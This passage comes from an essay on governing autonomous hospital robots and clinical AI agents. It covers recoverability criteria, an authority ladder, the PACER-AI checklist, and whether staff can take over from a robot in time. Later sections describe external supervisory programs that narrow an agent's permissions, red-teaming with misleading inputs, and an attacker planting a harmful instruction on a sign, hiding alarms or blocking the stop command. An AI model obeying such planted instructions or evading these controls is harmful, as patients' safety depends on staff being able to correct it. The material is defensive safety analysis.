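- **Reversibility or clinical compensability:** staff can undo the effect, or treatment can make up for it.
- **Consequence boundedness:** the harm stays limited even if nobody corrects the error.

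A weakness in one part can cancel out strengths in the others. If staff notice 99% of errors in time and can stop the robot in 99% of those cases, but can repair the damage in only 10%, they recover fully from about one error in ten. Averaging the three figures would give 69%, which greatly overstates how often staff recover fully.

### The ladder of authority and the PACER-AI checklist

Liu and Liu propose granting a robot authority for one kind of action at a time, using what they call a physical entrustment ladder. Entrustment is familiar from medical training, where a supervisor lets a trainee work more independently as the trainee proves able. A robot could likewise be allowed to raise the head of a bed on its own but need a nurse's approval to roll the patient over.

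*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (2026), by the same authors, describes a similar scale for decision-support software. The right-hand column applies the scale's five levels to an imaginary bed-turning robot.

| Level | Authority | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Show how long the patient has been on her back |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend turning her onto her left side |
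| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the turn and wait for a nurse to approve it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Turn her without asking, within fixed limits on angle and force |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Decide when and how to turn her, and revise the schedule as her condition changes |

The step from A2 to A3 matters most for supervision, because at A3 nobody approves each individual action. Liu and Liu say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks, and they do not treat the top of the scale as a goal.

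PACER-AI is their checklist for physical actions. The questions below are examples of what a hospital might ask about the same robot.

| Part of PACER-AI | Question about the bed-turning robot |
|---|---|
| Perception reliability | Can it find a drip line under a blanket? |
| Action scope and actuation envelope | Which turns may it make, and how far, fast and hard may it push? |
| Clinical context and control locus | Is this patient's spine stable, and who is in a position to stop the turn? |
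| Evidence through action-grounded validation | Has the maker tested complete turns? |
| Recoverability, responsibility and forensic sufficiency | Which failures can staff put right, who answers for them, and will the records show what happened? |

The question about evidence follows from Liu and Liu's view that validation should cover the whole loop of perception, decision and action, so separate scores for the camera software and the movement planner would not be enough. The surgical policies that copied a surgeon most closely broke the most safety limits, which is a good argument for this requirement.

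### Turning a patient in bed

Liu and Liu illustrate the rule with a decision flow for repositioning a patient, in which failing the recovery criteria leads to restriction, redesign or refusal. In an invented example, a robot with two padded arms rolls patients from their backs onto their sides every two hours to prevent skin damage from lying too long in one position. The hospital wants it to work at night without a nurse approving each turn. Its safety team lists credible failures and checks each against the four parts of recoverability.

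| Credible failure | Part that fails | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The oxygen tube slips off a patient's nose | None: an alarm sounds, and a nurse can put the tube back in time | The robot may turn her by itself |
| The robot strains the shoulder of a patient too drowsy to report pain | Detectability | Restriction: a nurse watches the turn |
| The power fails and the arms go slack while a patient is balanced on her hip | Interruptibility | Redesign: arms that hold their position without power |
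| A breathing tube comes out, and nobody on the ward can replace it | Clinical compensability | Restriction: a clinician who can replace it stays at the bedside |
| The robot twists an unstable spine and injures the spinal cord | Reversibility and consequence boundedness | Refusal |

Restricting the robot's use is enough when staff can recover from the failure in some patients, or when the right person is present. If the machine itself prevents recovery, redesign makes sense, and the maker must then repeat the tests. The hospital refuses permission if neither restriction nor redesign would help. Thousands of successful turns in other patients would not change the decision about the patient with an unstable spine, because the rule does not let a good record offset an injury that nobody can repair.

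How far an error can be undone may change overnight. In *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (2026), an article about software agents, Liu and Liu call the remaining opportunity for correction the recovery margin. It has at least three components: biological reserve (how much the patient's body can still tolerate), operational reserve (whether help can arrive in time) and epistemic reserve (whether staff have enough reliable information to act). At noon, a drowsy patient might have a nurse beside her and a working oxygen monitor. By three in the morning, her lungs may be worse, the nurse may be in another room and the sensor may have slipped off her finger. A loose oxygen tube would then be much more dangerous, even though the robot has not changed.

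A series of reasonable actions can also use up the margin. In the paper's example, an agent managing the blood-thinning drug warfarin postpones a blood test because the patient is travelling, continues the approved dose, reports that the last result was within the target range and closes the task. Each step may be defensible, but closing the task can delete the only reminder that the test is overdue. A robot that turns patients in bed could similarly skip one turn because the patient is asleep, then skip the next for the same reason.

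Liu and Liu want permissions to narrow automatically when the margin gets too small, since an alert alone leaves the agent free to continue. A supervisory program outside the agent's control would enforce this, and only a person could restore the permissions. The timing is harder with a robot, because it must not simply stop if it loses permission while a patient is half turned. It would need a tested way to finish the turn or lower the patient back down.

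### Whether a person can take over in time

Many of these decisions rely on a person stepping in. That works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until serious harm.

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Error | Time until serious harm | Could a supervisor prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A surgical instrument moves at 5 mm a second towards a nerve 1 mm away | 0.2 seconds | Almost never, since even a person waiting for a signal takes about that long to react |
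| A person falls from half standing | About 1 second | Only someone already supporting them |
| A breathing tube comes out | A few minutes | Yes, if an alarm sounds and someone nearby can replace it |
| A patient lies too long on one side | Hours | Yes, if somebody checks |
| A robot is misaligned with the spine before drilling | No harm until drilling starts | Only if the surgeon can detect the misalignment |

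The misaligned robot shows that having plenty of time is not enough. Robots that guide drills and screws need registration, which matches the robot's coordinates to the patient's anatomy. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* that current robots typically carry out a plan without independently checking the registration. A registration error therefore puts the instrument or implant in the wrong place unless the surgeon or the system detects it.

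People do not reliably detect registration errors. In the team's earlier work on spine surgery, users compared flat X-ray images with a three-dimensional model of the patient. They could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough for dependable checking. A study of the pelvis had similar results. Software is not yet reliable either. One automated checker failed in over 6% of cases, even within the narrow application it was designed for. A safety case that lists "the surgeon confirms the registration" as a safeguard would need evidence that surgeons can do so with the display they will have.

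Cho and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as robots perform parts of operations independently, because the surgeon must stay aware of steps they are not performing themselves. People still bear the legal and ethical responsibility. Wu and colleagues warn that shared control can make it unclear whether human oversight or a malfunction caused an error. For example, a nurse officially supervising a robot across the room could be held responsible for a fall even if she had only one second to prevent it.

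Liu and Liu propose assigning human control where intervention can affect the outcome. When an error would happen fast, a person decides beforehand whether the action may start, and a runtime monitor or mechanical limit handles any emergency. A nurse can take over later if the error develops slowly. Liu and Liu also want records detailed enough to assign responsibility fairly.

Keeping the supervisor involved may help. Cho and colleagues describe a system for drilling into the spine that combines augmented reality, force feedback and tracking of the surgeon's visual attention. It outperformed both a surgeon working alone and a robot working alone. STAR, a robot for soft-tissue surgery, adjusted how much it did by itself according to its confidence estimate. This reduced the operator's working time compared with manual control, while maintaining safety. If the confidence estimate were too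 high, however, the robot would hand over control too late.

Liu and Liu distinguish a warm takeover, by someone who has been taking part from time to time, from a cold takeover, by someone who has not. The surgeon in the rabbit operations, who selected each phase and could take back control, was prepared for a warm takeover, while a nurse answering an alarm from another room would face a cold one. Liu and Liu count a takeover as complete only when the clinician has worked out what has happened and accepted responsibility, not merely pressed a button to acknowledge the alarm.

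They propose testing takeovers by interrupting the agent, sometimes at random and sometimes when the recovery margin is small, then measuring how long the clinician needs to take over and how good the next decisions are. A hospital could test the bed-turning robot this way with a dummy and the usual night staff, who should not know when the interruption will come. Simulation could add rarer cases. According to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026), Mathias Unberath, a co-author of the review of surgeons' checks, has shown how digital replicas can test how well a robot handles unfamiliar situations.

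Patients can also act as a check by saying that something hurts or feels wrong, but they may be less likely to speak up if they overestimate the robot. *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery* reports a survey in which more than two-thirds of respondents believed a robot could perform most or all of the surgery. The question did not separate physical help from independent decisions, so the result is only weak evidence of overtrust. But three of 15 patients who had already had robot-assisted surgery were unsure whether a robot had been involved, which suggests that staff need to explain its role more clearly.

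### Six gates and the risk of attack

Recovery is harder if someone is trying to prevent it. A framework for healthcare robots that use foundation models, published in *npj Health Systems*, gives this danger more weight. It combines six gates with safeguards against software flaws and cyberattacks. Nandi (2026), in *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots*, reports that it recommends safety checks throughout a robot's life.

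The framework requires encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs. Developers should also try to trick the foundation model with misleading text, images and sounds, a practice called red-teaming. Filters should interpret the meaning of an input instead of just blocking keywords, and cover every type of input the robot receives. For example, a hospital that filtered only spoken commands could miss a harmful instruction on a sign in front of the robot's camera.

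Under both proposals, a capable model is not enough, protection has to continue while the robot is in use, and the robot's actions have to be recorded. The proposals complement each other because an attacker can disable several parts of recovery at once. Someone who gains control of the bed-turning robot might hide the oxygen alarm, block the stop command and raise the force limit. A hospital that had tested each safeguard against accidental faults would then have greatly overestimated its ability to recover. A stop button wired directly to the motors' power would be harder to attack over a network, but it would help only if the arms could hold the patient without power.

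### What strict limits could cost

No one has yet shown that either framework makes patients safer. According to Nandi's account of the six-gate framework, robots with substantial independent clinical roles have not reached routine use. Liu and Liu describe their proposal as conceptual and say that it needs empirical validation. In the article on software agents, they make two predictions and say that the framework would need rethinking if large enough studies contradicted them. The first is that signs of a small recovery margin help to predict failures, beyond what the severity of a patient's illness and the agent's task performance already reveal. The second is that limiting authority in response to those signs reduces failures compared with existing safeguards, without causing too many false alarms or too much work.

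The rule also depends on the list of credible failures. If the safety team doesn't think of a patient grabbing the bed rail during a turn, it won't check whether staff could recover from it. A thorough hazard survey, which ESHA is meant to provide, therefore has to come before the recoverability check.

A more fundamental objection is that some valuable actions are irreversible. Hospitals trust surgeons to remove bone and cut blood vessels because they are good at it, and a sufficiently good robot might deserve the same trust. Suppose surgeons make a certain error in 1% of operations and repair half of the resulting injuries, so 0.5% of patients suffer lasting harm. A robot that makes the error in 0.2% of operations but can never repair the injury would harm fewer people, so refusing to use it because its errors are final would be a mistake.

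It is hard to know that the robot is that good. Showing an error rate below 0.2% would take about 1,500 operations without the error, all with the same version of the policy. Limits based on recoverability therefore make most sense early on, when there is little evidence about the robot's competence. With a long enough record, a hospital could reasonably compare total expected harm instead. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad review, predicts that near-term use will favour validated subtasks within clinician-supervised procedures, and says that autonomous tasks must be fail-safe and recoverable.

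Limits on a robot's authority may also leave people who have few carers with less help. Suppose each of twenty residents in a care home needs to be turned in bed five times during a ten-hour night. If each turn takes two carers five minutes, the work takes 1,000 carer-minutes, but a single carer on duty has only 600. A robot that turned residents only while a carer watched would make the turns possible, but watching would take 500 minutes and leave the carer 100 for everything else. A robot that worked alone would free the carer, but help would take longer to arrive than in a better-staffed home if something went wrong.

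Liu and Liu recognise this conflict in their article on software agents. They think limited capacity for rescue may justify narrower authority where a clinician can provide timely care. Where timely care is unavailable, they want hospitals to compare restrictions with the realistic alternative, because restricting an agent can also cause harm. For example, a resident whom nobody turns may develop a pressure injury, and the comparison should include that risk. But Liu and Liu do not accept a lack of staff as a reason for unrestricted autonomy, and they call for better monitoring and rescue wherever possible.

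Patients may also disagree with the hospital about which risks are acceptable. Liu and Liu treat clinical approval and the patient's consent as separate requirements, and say that patients should be able to narrow or withdraw permission without going through the agent. A resident who cannot press a button or speak clearly would need another way to refuse a turn, such as through a carer who knows what it means when she pulls her arm away.
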